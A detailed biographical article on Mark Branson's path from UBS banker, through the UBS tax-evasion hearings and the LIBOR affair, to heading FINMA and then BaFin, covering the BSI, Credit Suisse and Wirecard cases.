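# Mark Branson's career: from Credit Suisse and UBS to the Swiss and German financial supervisors

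## Education, banking career and the two UBS scandals, 1986 to 2009

Mark Branson (born 1968) is a former banker with British and Swiss citizenship who has headed BaFin, Germany's Federal Financial Supervisory Authority, since August 2021. Before that he led FINMA, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority. Before becoming a supervisor, he worked for about three years at Credit Suisse and twelve at UBS, Switzerland's largest bank. Two of UBS's worst scandals fall partly in those twelve years. In the first, over American tax evasion, Branson apologised to the US Senate on the bank's behalf. The second, over the rigging of benchmark interest rates, overlaps with his time as head of the bank's securities business in Tokyo.

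A financial supervisor is a public authority that licenses banks, insurers and other financial firms, checks that they follow the rules and intervenes when they do not. Solvency supervision checks whether a firm can pay what it owes. Its main tool is capital requirements, the rules on how much of its owners' money a bank must have to absorb losses. Conduct supervision covers how a firm behaves, for example towards its customers or on money laundering. A bank can do well on one and badly on the other, for instance if it is financially very safe but helps its clients cheat. UBS had both kinds of trouble at once. In October 2008 the Swiss authorities had to put 6 billion francs into the bank, as Swissinfo's *US fight against UBS intensifies* recounts, and by then American authorities were already well into an investigation of its treatment of clients.

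According to BaFin's *Curriculum Vitae*, Branson studied mathematics and management at Trinity College, Cambridge, and took a master's degree at Lancaster University in operational research, the use of mathematical models to plan and run organisations, between 1986 and 1990. He then spent three years in the business modelling group of the consultancy Coopers & Lybrand in London. In 1994 he joined Credit Suisse, also in London, in operations, the side of a bank that processes and records trades. His last post there was head of customer support. He moved to UBS in 1997, again in operations, at its investment bank Warburg Dillon Read.

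Branson later became head of communications in Zurich, responsible for communications and branding across the UBS group. In 2006 he became chief executive of UBS Securities Japan and the bank's country head in Tokyo. His last UBS post, back in Zurich, was chief financial officer of the wealth management and Swiss bank division, where he was responsible for finance and risk control.

The dates given for Branson's jobs do not quite match. The table in BaFin's CV has a single entry for 1999 to 2005, ending with the communications job, while the text beside it and FINMA's *Mark Branson* both date that job from 2001, so the entry presumably includes earlier posts. The table also ends the Tokyo job in 2007, but Branson told the Senate in July 2008 that he had been finance chief for five months, which would mean he started around February 2008.

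### How UBS served American clients from Switzerland

US taxpayers owe tax on their worldwide income. An American may legally keep money in Zurich, but must declare the account and pay tax on what it earns. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, could not easily check whether Americans were doing this, because Swiss law forbade bankers to reveal who their clients were.

From 2001 the IRS tried to narrow the gap by contract, and UBS signed a Qualified Intermediary agreement. John DiCicco, acting head of the Justice Department's tax division, explained the terms to the Senate in *Statement of John DiCicco* (2009). The bank had to document whether each account holder was American. If an American held US securities, the bank had to report the income to the IRS and, where necessary, withhold tax. It had nothing to report on accounts without US securities, though the client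 still owed the tax.

UBS therefore gave its American clients a choice. They could sign a form, the W-9, that identified them to the IRS, or they could sell their US securities. If they did neither, UBS forced the sale. The agreement allowed this. The fraud involved accounts that UBS bankers and managers helped some clients open in the names of offshore companies. The agreement did not require banks to report accounts belonging to foreign companies, so the Americans behind them could keep both their US securities and their secrecy.

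The bank also went looking for such clients. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, under its chairman, the Michigan Democrat Carl Levin, examined UBS in 2008 together with LGT, a bank in Liechtenstein. Much of the evidence on UBS came from Bradley Birkenfeld, who had worked for four years in its Geneva office and who pleaded guilty that June to conspiring to defraud the IRS. The transcript of the hearings, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Tax Haven Banks and U.S. Tax Compliance* (2008), sets out what the investigators had found:

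- UBS gave each private banker a yearly target for new money. In January 2007 the head of the Americas business urged his bankers to raise the figure from 17 million francs each to 60 million.
- About 20 Swiss-based bankers had made some 300 trips to the United States since 2003, sometimes declaring on arrival that they were not there on business. They had no American licence to sell securities.
- Some carried encrypted computers, and UBS trained them to notice when American officials were watching them.
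- By the bank's own estimate, 19,000 American clients held undeclared accounts with nearly $18 billion in them.

Later evidence suggested that the travel was even busier. Levin (2009), in *Tax Haven Banks and U.S. Tax Compliance*, quoted an internal UBS report from 2004 in which 32 advisers were each recorded as spending 30 days a year in the United States and seeing four clients a day. That comes to 3,840 meetings, and the UBS report gave a figure of about 3,800 clients visited. DiCicco described the figure as a count of meetings, which is more accurate because an adviser may have seen the same client more than once.

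### The apology of July 2008

On 17 July 2008 the subcommittee called Martin Liechti, the head of UBS's Americas wealth business, who invoked the Fifth Amendment and declined to answer questions. LGT sent nobody. Branson, the last witness, had come from Zurich voluntarily. He opened with an apology, saying that "UBS genuinely regrets any compliance failures that may have occurred" and promising that the bank would not try to minimise them. He said UBS would stop offering American residents offshore banking or securities services except through companies licensed in the United States. While it wound the business down, it would open no new accounts, and its Swiss advisers could not travel to America to meet clients. It would also help the American government identify clients suspected of tax fraud, provided that the requests went through the Swiss government.

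While apologising, Branson maintained that the cross-border business as such "was and is entirely legal in both Switzerland and the United States", because the IRS agreement allowed for Americans with undeclared accounts and no US securities. He said that employees had broken written policies against such things as sham companies, and that "our controls and our supervision were inadequate". He was therefore admitting to weak checking by the bank, which was less than the senators alleged. They argued that secrecy was the product UBS had been selling.

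The senators pressed Branson on that difference. Levin read out a training exercise in which American officials stop a UBS banker and search his handheld computer, which luckily holds "only very short remarks of the different meetings and no names". Branson said this was about data protection, since Swiss law punished disclosing a client's name. Levin pointed out that the text was about storing names, and Branson agreed that storing one would not be disclosure. The ranking Republican, Norm Coleman, asked who in America had known about the visits. Branson said he did not know of anyone who had. Coleman then cited government travel data showing that the same group of bankers had made a dozen trips between January and April 2008, after the date on which, according to UBS's lawyers, that travel had stopped. Branson replied that there might be innocent explanations, that he had not seen the data,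 and that he was "absolutely confident" staff understood the ban.

Levin nonetheless thanked Branson, called the new position very welcome and hoped that other banks would follow it. In the trade press, *Finance chief says UBS regrets tax evasion aid* (2008) described the apology as the perfect defence. In Switzerland, however, UBS was under attack for agreeing to cooperate at all, as Levin remarked eight days later.

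### The settlement and the fight over names

The legal case continued after the apology. On 1 July 2008, a federal court in Miami had allowed the IRS to serve UBS with a "John Doe" summons, an order for information about people whose names the IRS does not know. The IRS served it four days after Branson's testimony. In November, a grand jury indicted Raoul Weil, a UBS executive, for allegedly overseeing the American business. A jury acquitted him in 2014.

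On 18 February 2009 UBS settled the criminal case against the bank through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company meets the agreement's terms. UBS admitted that it had taken part in a scheme to defraud the United States from 2000 to 2007 and that it had failed to investigate credible allegations effectively. It agreed to close the business and pay $780 million. According to Levin, about $380 million of this was profit from the accounts and $400 million was back tax with interest. The SEC (2009), the American securities regulator, had brought its own charges, which UBS settled with $200 million of the surrendered profit.

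UBS also handed over some names at once, between 250 and 300 according to the Swiss president. The IRS wanted all of them, and on 19 February the US government asked the Miami court to enforce the summons. Swiss law allowed a client's file to be opened only for tax fraud, which required deception such as a false document, and not for tax evasion, meaning a failure to declare income. If UBS gave the IRS everything, its staff risked prosecution in Switzerland. But if the bank lost in the American courts and still refused, US prosecutors could revive the criminal case and use its own admissions against it.

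Branson returned to the subcommittee on 4 March 2009 to defend UBS's refusal to hand over the names. He admitted wrongdoing more directly than he had in July, when he spoke of failures that "may have occurred". International Business Times' *UBS refuses to give U.S. names, replaces chairman* quoted him as saying, "We deeply regret our breaches of U.S. laws." He said that UBS had done all it lawfully could and that the IRS was using the courts to settle a dispute that diplomats should resolve.

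Levin replied that the diplomatic route did not work. Switzerland would answer requests under the tax treaty only if they named the taxpayer, and Swiss secrecy concealed the names. Seven months earlier, at Swiss urging, the United States had tried a treaty request without names. The Swiss had so far found twelve clients whose details they could release, and those twelve had a right of appeal. Levin also rejected the idea that this was a clash between two equally respectable legal traditions. UBS's bankers had come to America to help Americans break American law, and in his view secrecy used for that purpose was part of the crime. His argument is the stronger one on the bank's guilt, but it does not answer Branson's practical point that the employees who would have to hand over the files could go to prison for it.

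At one point Levin told Branson that his answers were "needlessly evasive". Some of the friction was over the number of clients and accounts. In July the bank had estimated 19,000 clients. The figure in the lawsuit was up to 52,000 accounts, taken from an internal report of 2004. Branson now confirmed about 47,000 accounts as of the previous September, according to the Associated Press, though other reports of the hearing give 48,000. One client may hold several accounts, so the figures need not conflict, but Levin complained that nobody could tell how many people were involved. Reports also differ on how many accounts UBS had closed. According to Swissinfo, Branson said that the bank had closed roughly 14,000 investment accounts, while the Associated Press reported him as saying that nearly all the accounts were closed.

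In August 2009 the IRS, the Justice Department, UBS and Switzerland settled the dispute with an agreement under which the IRS was to receive details of thousands more accounts, as the Justice Department later recorded.

Branson took over the division's finances and risk control after the period that UBS's admissions cover. For most of that period he ran communications in Zurich or the business in Tokyo. Neither Levin's opening statement of March 2009 nor DiCicco's written testimony mentions him. Swissinfo quotes DiCicco as telling the hearing that UBS executives "certainly knew what was going on", but the remark was about the bank's executives in general.

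### The rigging of LIBOR and TIBOR

The second scandal, which involved LIBOR and TIBOR, came to light after Branson had left the bank. These were benchmark interest rates, set in London and Tokyo and used to price other loans and contracts. Each working day a panel of banks submitted figures for what it cost to borrow. The yen LIBOR panel had sixteen banks in those years. The administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the other eight.

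A trader could profit from this because many derivatives pay out according to the benchmark on a particular day. Suppose a trader holds contracts on 1 trillion yen that pay three months' interest at LIBOR. Each hundredth of a percentage point on the rate is worth 25 million yen. If one bank raises its submission by two hundredths and stays within the middle eight, the average rises by a quarter of a hundredth, and the trader gains about 6 million yen. That gain is small relative to the position, but the trader can ask for another change whenever contracts fall due. The trader can also ask people at other banks, directly or through brokers, and if three banks comply, the average moves three times as far. The other parties to the contracts lose the same amount as the trader gains.

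In December 2011 Japan's financial regulators penalised UBS Securities Japan because one of its traders had tried to influence submissions in this way. They dated the conduct from 2007. Branson was chief executive of the company until the end of that year or shortly after, so by their dating the conduct overlapped with at most the last year or so of his time in Tokyo. American and British authorities, looking at UBS as a whole, later dated the misconduct from 2005 to 2010, which covers his entire time there. In December 2012 UBS agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to American, British and Swiss authorities, and the Japanese subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud. A London jury convicted the trader, Tom Hayes, in 2015. The UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction in July 2025 because the judge had misdirected the jury.

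No authority accused Branson of taking part in the rigging or of knowing about it, but his next job created a possible conflict of interest. From January 2010 he headed the banks division at FINMA, one of the authorities that investigated UBS over LIBOR, and the case involved the company he had run. Branson recused himself from UBS's LIBOR matters, but Swiss politicians still criticised the arrangement. Even with his recusal, FINMA staff were investigating a company that one of their own senior managers used to lead.

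## Leading the Swiss supervisor FINMA, 2010 to 2021

Branson joined FINMA on 1 January 2010 as head of its Banks division. He also became deputy chief executive in 2013, then succeeded Patrick Raaflaub as chief executive in April 2014 and stayed until the end of April 2021. FINMA had only begun work in 2009, after Switzerland merged its banking commission, its insurance supervisor and its money-laundering control authority. The two largest banks it supervised were Branson's former employers, UBS and Credit Suisse. He took no part in the LIBOR case against UBS.

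### How FINMA works and what it may do

FINMA has a board of directors, which sets its strategy, and an executive board under the chief executive, which runs the supervision. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 130. Sitzung* (2021), the transcript of a hearing that April, Branson told German members of parliament that every member of the board of directors comes from outside the authority. Only the chair works full time, and members may not have a second job in the financial industry. The board of directors approves regulation, oversees the management and has a decisive role in operational matters of great importance. It also chooses the chief executive, subject to approval by the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government. As chief executive for seven years, Branson ran FINMA from day to day but shared the biggest decisions with the board of directors.

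FINMA's staff is small for the size of the financial centre. FINMA (2023) put it at 600 people for more than 500 banks, 180 insurers and hundreds of other firms. Between 2020 and 2022, about 40 full-time posts in the Banks division covered UBS and Credit Suisse together. FINMA inspected each of the two about 20 times a year and sent each an annual letter with a rating and a list of demands. Private audit firms also check the banks. Each bank chooses and pays its own auditor, according to *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's report on Credit Suisse's collapse.

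If a firm breaks the rules, FINMA can reprimand it, restrict its business, confiscate the profit it made from the breach or withdraw its licence. It can also ban individuals from the industry for some years and report suspected crimes to prosecutors. It could not impose fines during Branson's time there, and FINMA (2024) was still asking for that power in December 2024. Confiscation alone is a weak deterrent because it takes only what the bank gained by breaking the rules, so a bank that thinks it may escape detection still has a reason to take the risk.

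### Capital for large banks, simpler rules for small ones

In Branson's first years at FINMA, a main task was making the big banks safer. The state had rescued UBS in 2008, and in 2012 Switzerland introduced special requirements for banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. Rules from 2016 gave UBS and Credit Suisse until the end of 2019 to reach capital of 5% of their total exposure, roughly everything they had lent, invested or promised. The basic international minimum was 3%.

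Branson thought that supervisors could not prevent every large loss by watching banks. He told the German MPs that nobody at a supervisor watches every trader and risk manager, and that now and then a single position will cause a huge loss that no outsider saw coming. A bank with enough capital survives it. Frank Schäffler, a Free Democrat, raised the usual objection that higher capital requirements make banks less competitive and restrict lending. Branson replied that only well-capitalised banks stay competitive in the long run. American requirements were the highest outside Switzerland, he said, and nobody thought the big American banks were uncompetitive. His reply dealt with competitiveness better than with lending, about which he said only that a solid banking system would be good for customers in the end.

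The Parliamentary Investigation Committee found that after 2015 the government made concessions to the large banks despite objections from FINMA and the Swiss National Bank. Both authorities also wanted a public liquidity backstop, a state guarantee for central-bank loans to a bank in trouble, by 2018 at the latest. The government did not settle the outlines until spring 2022, and Credit Suisse collapsed before parliament passed the law.

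FINMA offered small banks simpler rules if they held more capital. It tested the idea from July 2018, and the small banks regime became permanent in January 2020. A bank in the two lowest of FINMA's five size categories can apply if its capital is at least 8% of its total exposure, its liquid assets cover 110% of the outflows expected in a month of heavy withdrawals, and its stable funding at least matches its loans to customers. Banks in the regime no longer have to calculate risk-weighted assets. Normally a bank multiplies each loan by a weight for its riskiness and holds capital against the result, which takes staff and software that a village savings bank can hardly afford. Branson later argued for simpler rules for small banks in Europe too.

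### New technology

FINMA called its approach to financial innovation "technology-neutral", meaning that it does not ask firms to favour one technology or process over another (Hamblin, 2021, *Mark Branson to move from FINMA to BaFin*). A firm that makes payments over a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, must still check its customers for money laundering. Since 2019 a company that is not a bank has been able to apply for a lighter fintech licence, which allows it to hold up to 100 million francs of customers' money as long as it does not lend the money out or pay interest on it.

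Even when supervision is neutral, it can be unclear which rules apply to a product that fits no existing category. Branson's example in 2021 was the stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a fixed value against a currency. It partly resembles a bank deposit, but it could also count as a payment system or a security. He thought an authority responsible for the whole financial sector could handle such products better, because it can bring the different specialists together.

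FINMA was then examining an application from Diem, a stablecoin project backed by Facebook. Branson saw a need for such a project because sending money across borders was slow and expensive, and he did not think a new payment system had to be less stable than a bank. He considered it a political question how far private companies should be allowed to create money. Diem withdrew its Swiss application in May 2021, so FINMA never had to decide on it.

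### Money laundering and the BSI case

When Branson left, FINMA said it had given more and more priority to conduct supervision, especially of money laundering, after he became chief executive (FINMA 2021). It was issuing more than ten enforcement rulings a year in that field (FINMA 2017). Branson gained a reputation as a tough enforcer who held senior bankers personally responsible. He told Euromoney, in *Private banking architects*, that most of the great money-laundering scandals had happened because banks failed to follow existing rules rather than because the rules were faulty. He doubted that more detailed rules would help, because people who tick boxes feel less responsible for the result.

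BSI, a private bank in Lugano, had certainly failed to follow them. Between 2011 and 2015 it handled large sums connected with 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund at the centre of a corruption scandal. FINMA's *BSI in serious breach of money laundering regulations* (2016) describes one group of clients with about 100 accounts, whose transfers the bank did not properly examine:

- A client explained a deposit of $20 million as a "gift", and the bank was content with that.
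- An account received more than $98 million, and the bank made no effort to find out why.
- On a single day $20 million passed through a series of accounts inside BSI before going on to another bank, which is often a clear sign of laundering.

BSI also served several state funds, which paid fees well above the market rate, and senior management did not ask why. These clients were the bank's largest and most profitable. In 2012 an employee complained to management that the team was carrying out their transactions "without really knowing what we are doing and why", but nothing happened. The adviser responsible for the clients was notably uncooperative with the compliance department and was among the bank's top earners.

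At the end of 2013 FINMA warned BSI about the risks and pressed it for explanations, but the bank's directors and executives decided to keep the clients. FINMA opened formal proceedings in 2015. According to FINMA, the bank's failings lasted until April of that year, more than a year after the warning.

In May 2016 FINMA, which had no power to impose fines, ordered the confiscation of 95 million francs in profits and opened proceedings against two former top managers. EFG International, another Swiss banking group, was already buying BSI. FINMA approved the purchase on condition that EFG absorb and dissolve BSI within 12 months and give the managers responsible no senior posts. Singapore's supervisor had found similar failures at BSI's subsidiary there and announced that it would withdraw the subsidiary's licence and fine it about 13 million Singapore dollars.

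Swissinfo's *Dealing with Swiss money laundering miscreants* called this by far the most radical action the Swiss authorities had yet taken. According to finews.asia's *1MDB Move Is Money-Laundering Warning for Other Financial Institutions*, Branson said FINMA had never had to close a bank of that size, and that because of the takeover the question of closing this one had not arisen.

BSI appealed. In November 2019 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed the serious breaches but rejected the figure of 95 million. The court held in *BSI case* (2019) that FINMA may estimate particular items of income or cost if it cannot reasonably establish them, but may not simply estimate the total. FINMA had also justified the sum partly on the grounds that it had confiscated nothing from BSI in a separate case involving Brazilian clients, and the court saw no reason to offset one case against the other.

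FINMA recalculated the sum and arrived at 70 million francs, about a quarter less (FINMA, 2020). By then it had also concluded its cases against individuals. It banned two people from the industry for several years, and both appealed. It found a serious breach by a third but ordered nothing further, and it closed the case of a fourth, who had promised not to take a management post at a supervised firm. It reprimanded four others. The court's ruling on the main point, the bank's guilt, supports Branson's reputation for enforcement, but FINMA had calculated the sum carelessly and took more than four years to correct it.

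### Credit Suisse up to April 2021

In March 2021 Credit Suisse closed four funds that it ran with Greensill Capital, a British firm that paid companies' suppliers early and collected the money from the companies later. Clients had about $10 billion in the funds and had recovered about $7 billion of it by July 2023. Archegos, an American investment firm that had made very large bets on shares through derivatives with several banks, collapsed in the same month as the funds closed. Credit Suisse lost $5 billion on Archegos, more than any other bank, according to FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023).

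FINMA already regarded Credit Suisse as a problem and in 2020 had moved it to the highest of its four levels of supervision. That year it had also looked into the bank's Greensill funds, after defects in them became public, and formally reprimanded the bank. Credit Suisse introduced new controls under pressure from FINMA, but the funds still collapsed within about a year.

In Branson's last weeks, FINMA banned Credit Suisse from taking on new business in asset management and investment banking that would add risk or complexity. It also suspended bonuses for people who might have been involved and imposed a capital surcharge on asset management. In April it capped the risks that the group and its investment bank could take on. Credit Suisse cut its dividend and stopped buying back its own shares, after spending 305 million francs on them.

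The German MPs questioned Branson about all this on 14 April. Lisa Paus, a Green, cited a Swiss newspaper report that he had personally warned the bank's chairman and chief executive about Greensill, to no effect. She asked whether he saw a failure of supervision or a gap in the law. Branson would not discuss an individual bank. He said it was "far too early" to draw lessons, but there were no signs of either problem. He also argued that the losses, though very painful, showed the value of large buffers, because the banks could absorb them.

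That was true of Credit Suisse in April 2021, when it raised 1.7 billion francs in new capital and carried on. Branson's answer on supervision is harder to accept, since FINMA had examined the Greensill funds the year before and the remedies had not worked. In his defence, FINMA's investigation later found that the bank had made "partly false and overly optimistic" statements to it about Greensill, as Swissinfo's *Credit Suisse slammed for ‘serious breaches’ in Greensill debacle* reported.

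### The verdicts after the rescue

Clients withdrew 138 billion francs of deposits from Credit Suisse in the last quarter of 2022. After a second run in March 2023, the authorities arranged for UBS to take over the bank with state support. FINMA reviewed its own work, and parliament held an inquiry. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) blamed years of mismanagement by the bank's directors and executives, and found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis.

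FINMA defended its record with figures from Branson's time and that of his successors. Since 2012 it had completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 inspections, which led to 382 demands, 113 of them about high or critical risks. It concluded that it had exhausted its legal powers.

The committee agreed that the supervision had been intensive, but not that FINMA had tried everything. FINMA made most of its demands by letter, sometimes repeating the same one for several years, and very rarely issued a formal ruling. The committee also regretted that FINMA had never withdrawn its recognition that the bank's leadership guaranteed proper business conduct. FINMA's own account of bonuses supports the criticism. In February 2017 it pressed Credit Suisse to pay less after a loss, and accepted the bank's explanation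 for not doing so. It never tested its powers over pay in court, because it expected to lose.

In its review, FINMA also asked for new powers, including fines, regular publication of its proceedings and a system that records which senior manager is responsible for what. These requests are hard to reconcile with Branson's 2021 remark that nothing pointed to a gap in the law.

### The capital relief of 2017

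The committee was most critical of a decision from Branson's time. In 2017 FINMA granted Credit Suisse AG, the parent company that owned the group's subsidiaries, a "regulatory filter" that cancelled out the effect of an accounting change. The parent had previously valued its subsidiaries as one portfolio, so a gain on one subsidiary could offset a loss on another. After the change, it had to value each one separately, at the purchase price or the current value, whichever was lower.

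Suppose a parent company bought two subsidiaries for 10 billion francs each, and one is now worth 6 billion and the other 14 billion. As a portfolio, they are still worth the 20 billion it paid. Valued separately, they count as 6 and 10 billion, because the parent may not record the gain on the second, and its capital falls by 4 billion. The filter allowed the parent to add the 4 billion back when it calculated its capital for FINMA, but only up to the unrecorded gains on its other subsidiaries. If the second subsidiary then dropped to 12 billion, the parent could add back only 2 billion, so the filter protected its capital less when the healthier subsidiaries lost value too.

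FINMA had expected the filter to be worth about 8 billion francs, but it came to 15.3 billion when Credit Suisse first used it at the end of 2019. In *Auswirkungen des regulatorischen Filters auf die Credit Suisse*, written for the inquiry, Birchler (2024) calculated that without the filter the parent's capital would have been 10% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2019, three percentage points less than with it, and would have fallen to 5% by the third quarter of 2022. The filter eventually made up half of the parent's reported capital. The committee found that without it Credit Suisse would have missed its capital requirements marginally in 2021 and significantly in 2022.

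In FINMA's favour, the filter did not relax the previous rules, as Birchler points out. It spared the bank a tightening that the Swiss National Bank had argued for. FINMA said it had struck a bargain. Since 2013 the law had obliged it to grant the parent company a different and less transparent kind of relief, which it wanted to abolish. It said that Credit Suisse would agree to the abolition only in return for the filter, and that the government's consent also depended on this.

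The committee found no evidence of such a condition. It considered the filter lawful but inappropriate, and could not understand why FINMA had removed a concession only to reintroduce it in another form. The filter also hid the parent's weakness from investors. Credit Suisse published the amount every quarter, but according to Birchler it did so inconspicuously in the text and without showing how it had calculated it.

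Branson was chief executive when FINMA made the decision, and Thomas Bauer chaired the board. According to The Swiss Times' *CS-PUK report* (2024), the newspaper group Tamedia wrote that both men and Ueli Maurer, then finance minister, "became part of the problem instead of the solution". Roger Nordmann, a Social Democrat on the committee, was milder, saying that FINMA had been "pressured" into the filter and that it would be unfair to criticise it alone, according to The Swiss Times' *CS-PUK* (2024). FINMA, by then under new leadership, replied that it had thought the filter necessary in the political situation at the time. It acknowledged the criticism that the filter had no limit in time or amount.

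The filter mattered most after Branson had left, because the parent's capital without it fell significantly from the third quarter of 2021. His successors left the filter in place, but from April 2022 they pressed the bank for plans to strengthen its capital in an emergency. They also prepared a possible restructuring and backed the sale to UBS. The extra liquidity that FINMA had demanded in 2020, under Branson, helped them by absorbing the withdrawals of late 2022. Without the filter, Credit Suisse might have had to raise capital sooner, but Birchler thought it hardly possible to judge whether that would have saved the bank.

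## Wirecard, the appointment and the reorganisation of BaFin

BaFin needed a new president in 2021 because of Wirecard, a payments company near Munich in the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Wirecard became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash and half of its revenue did not exist. BaFin had received warnings about Wirecard for years and had taken action against some of the critics instead of the company, though the blame for such a fraud lies first with the people who commit it and then with the auditors who sign the accounts.

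Germany created BaFin in 2002 by merging its separate supervisors for banks, insurers and securities trading. BaFin is about five times the size of FINMA. In the BaFin interview *Modernisation must become part of our DNA* (November 2021), Branson said it had almost 3,000 employees and supervised more than 4,000 companies. Those companies fund BaFin through levies, and the finance ministry oversees it.

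### The warnings about Wirecard

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. This gives them a reason to look for fraud, but also a reason to spread false rumours. In February 2019, after the Financial Times had reported on suspected accounting fraud at Wirecard, BaFin suspected such rumours and banned new short positions in Wirecard's shares for two months. It then filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

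Investors took the ban as a vote of confidence in Wirecard, as Storbeck and Müller (2025) recount in *German watchdog says Wirecard mistakes have made it more willing to ‘step on toes’*. To justify the ban, BaFin had given ESMA, the European Union's securities supervisor, selective and incomplete information. Matthew Earl, a London short seller who had co-written a report on Wirecard in 2016, told a parliamentary inquiry that he had called BaFin's whistleblower hotline but found no interest there.

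Branson told the two journalists that BaFin had sent "mixed signals into the market". He noted that everyone now had the benefit of hindsight, but said the Financial Times had broadly been right and "ours got it wrong". The admission was clear, though it was easier for him to make because he was in Bern at the time.

Nobody examined Wirecard's accounts effectively either. Accounting enforcement, the official examination of listed companies' published accounts for errors, had two stages in Germany. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP, or DPR in German), handled the first, and BaFin became involved only in the second. In February 2019 BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard's accounts, but the panel had not finished when the company collapsed 16 months later. Fabio De Masi, a Left Party member of parliament, later said there were expert opinions of more than 100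 pages on whether BaFin or the panel had been responsible.

ESMA reviewed the affair and reported in November 2020. It found weaknesses in BaFin's independence from companies and the government, in how BaFin and the panel monitored the market, and in the panel's examinations.

### Scholz's plan and Branson's appointment

In January 2021 the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, dismissed BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, and his deputy, Elisabeth Roegele, over their handling of the scandal, according to Central Banking's *New Bafin president takes up role*. Hufeld had led the authority since 2015. In February Scholz presented a seven-point plan to reform it, which included closer supervision of complex firms, a task force for inspections, a new procedure for accounting enforcement and a stronger president. Much of the plan needed legislation, which came in June with the Act to Strengthen Financial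 Market Integrity (FISG in German).

On 22 March Scholz announced that he had chosen Branson so that supervision "gets more bite", according to The Republic's *Swiss regulator tapped to lead German financial supervisor*. FINMA said its board very much regretted the decision, and called the appointment a sign of FINMA's international standing. Branson took up the post on 2 August.

The length of Branson's appointment is less certain. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, described the law as of August 2020 in *Rechtsstellung des Präsidenten und der Direktoren der Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht*. The federal president appoints BaFin's president and directors on the government's proposal, normally for eight years. The term may exceptionally be shorter, but not less than five years, and reappointment is possible. BaFin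 (2021) gave no term when it announced Branson's arrival. An eight-year term would end in the summer of 2029, while a five-year term would have run out in the summer of 2026 and needed renewing. He was still president in late May 2026, when BaFin announced another reorganisation.

### What Branson told the Bundestag

The Bundestag's finance committee questioned Branson by video for an hour on 14 April 2021, after his nomination but before he took office. He was careful about judging an authority he did not yet know, but his answers in the Bundestag transcript still amount to a plan for BaFin.

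Matthias Hauer, a Christian Democrat, asked how he would change BaFin's culture. Branson said he was no fan of culture programmes or large culture projects. He thought an organisation changes over time through what its leaders say and, even more, what they do. He wanted BaFin to be "proactive", though he disliked the word and could not find a better one.

Kay Gottschalk of the AfD said the Wirecard inquiry had shown that Hufeld learned only very late in 2020, and in passing, of reports his own staff had sent to the finance ministry about the two-stage procedure. Branson replied that information can easily get stuck in an authority of over 2,700 people, and cited the saying that bad news travels up. He said supervisors should know that nobody will judge them badly merely because something has gone wrong at a firm they watch, but that they fail if they neither react to warning signs nor pass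 them on. He thought a flatter hierarchy would help. He was less hopeful about communication between departments, since he had never seen an organisation with more than 50 employees that had no silos.

His most concrete criticism was that BaFin worked almost entirely from its desks, so he welcomed the planned task force, which would make it easier to inspect firms on site.

The committee also asked about staff trading, a sensitive subject because BaFin employees had traded Wirecard shares before the company collapsed. Branson wanted simple, strict rules that came close to a ban. He said people who work for a supervisor have to accept that they cannot pick stocks and day-trade in supervised companies on the side. De Masi thought the planned rules were too modest and pointed to the European Commission's code, which also considers conflicts of interest within the family. Branson answered that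 the further a rule extends into family life, the harder it is to enforce under employment law, and that very complex codes can weaken control. His defence of simple rules is reasonable, but it does not settle what to do about an employee whose spouse trades.

Cansel Kiziltepe, a Social Democrat, asked Branson about a proposal in a study by the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research to end the ministry's right to give BaFin instructions. Branson did not take up the proposal. He thought parliament should pass FISG first and not rush such a tricky question. In the meantime, the ministry and BaFin could revise the written principles on how the ministry exercises its oversight. He said BaFin had to be independent in its day-to-day supervision but also accountable for what it does. He considered independence from the financial industry at least as important.

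Lisa Paus, who had pressed Branson on Credit Suisse, also asked whether the government had questioned him about the bank's losses before nominating him. Branson confirmed that he and the government had discussed Greensill, but he could not remember the date. When Paus asked whether the discussion had concerned his personal responsibility, he repeated only that the case had become public during his nomination and that they had talked about it.

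### The new units

Most of the reorganisation was the ministry's work. The plan predated Branson's nomination, though the ministry had asked his opinion on the draft changes to BaFin's founding law, its own oversight of BaFin and the choice of directors. A team of about 100 people from the ministry, BaFin and outside firms began carrying out the plan in the spring, and the new units opened within about two weeks of his arrival. BaFin's *Reform as a long-distance race* (2021) lists 40 measures, about two thirds of them complete by the autumn, and about 150 new posts.

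The focus units supervise firms whose business is too complex or too new to fit neatly into one department. Wirecard is an example, as it owned a bank but reported making most of its money elsewhere. Normally a bank supervisor looks at the bank and a securities supervisor at the shares. A focus unit is supposed to look at the whole firm, find the critical risks and act on them. By the autumn of 2021 these units were supervising 17 banks, insurers, securities firms and payment companies.

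The task force steps in when a firm is suspected of breaking the rules. It can send BaFin's own auditors and forensic investigators to the firm at short notice and borrow specialists from other departments. It produces an audit that BaFin can act on. One office coordinates the task force and the focus units and reports directly to the president.

The Data Intelligence Unit collects and analyses the large volumes of data BaFin receives. Its first product was a prototype "supervisor cockpit", a screen that shows supervisors the most relevant information about a firm. Branson said in November 2021 that better use of data would take years. BaFin has since added a machine-learning algorithm to ALMA, the market analysis system that supervisors use to look for suspicious patterns among what may be millions of transactions. The software can suggest where to look more closely, but people decide what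 to do. Branson's view of such tools has not changed since the hearing, where he said that BaFin could try out artificial intelligence but that the human supervisor remained central.

BaFin had had a central office for whistleblowers since 2016 to deal with calls like Earl's. In August 2021 it reorganised the office to rank tips by risk and follow them up, under a regulation that the ministry had issued in July. A new Market Contact Group within the office takes information from people in the financial sector, who could include short sellers. Branson had warned the committee that such channels also carry weak and misleading signals. Even with a better hotline, BaFin still has the difficult job of judging which tips deserve attention.

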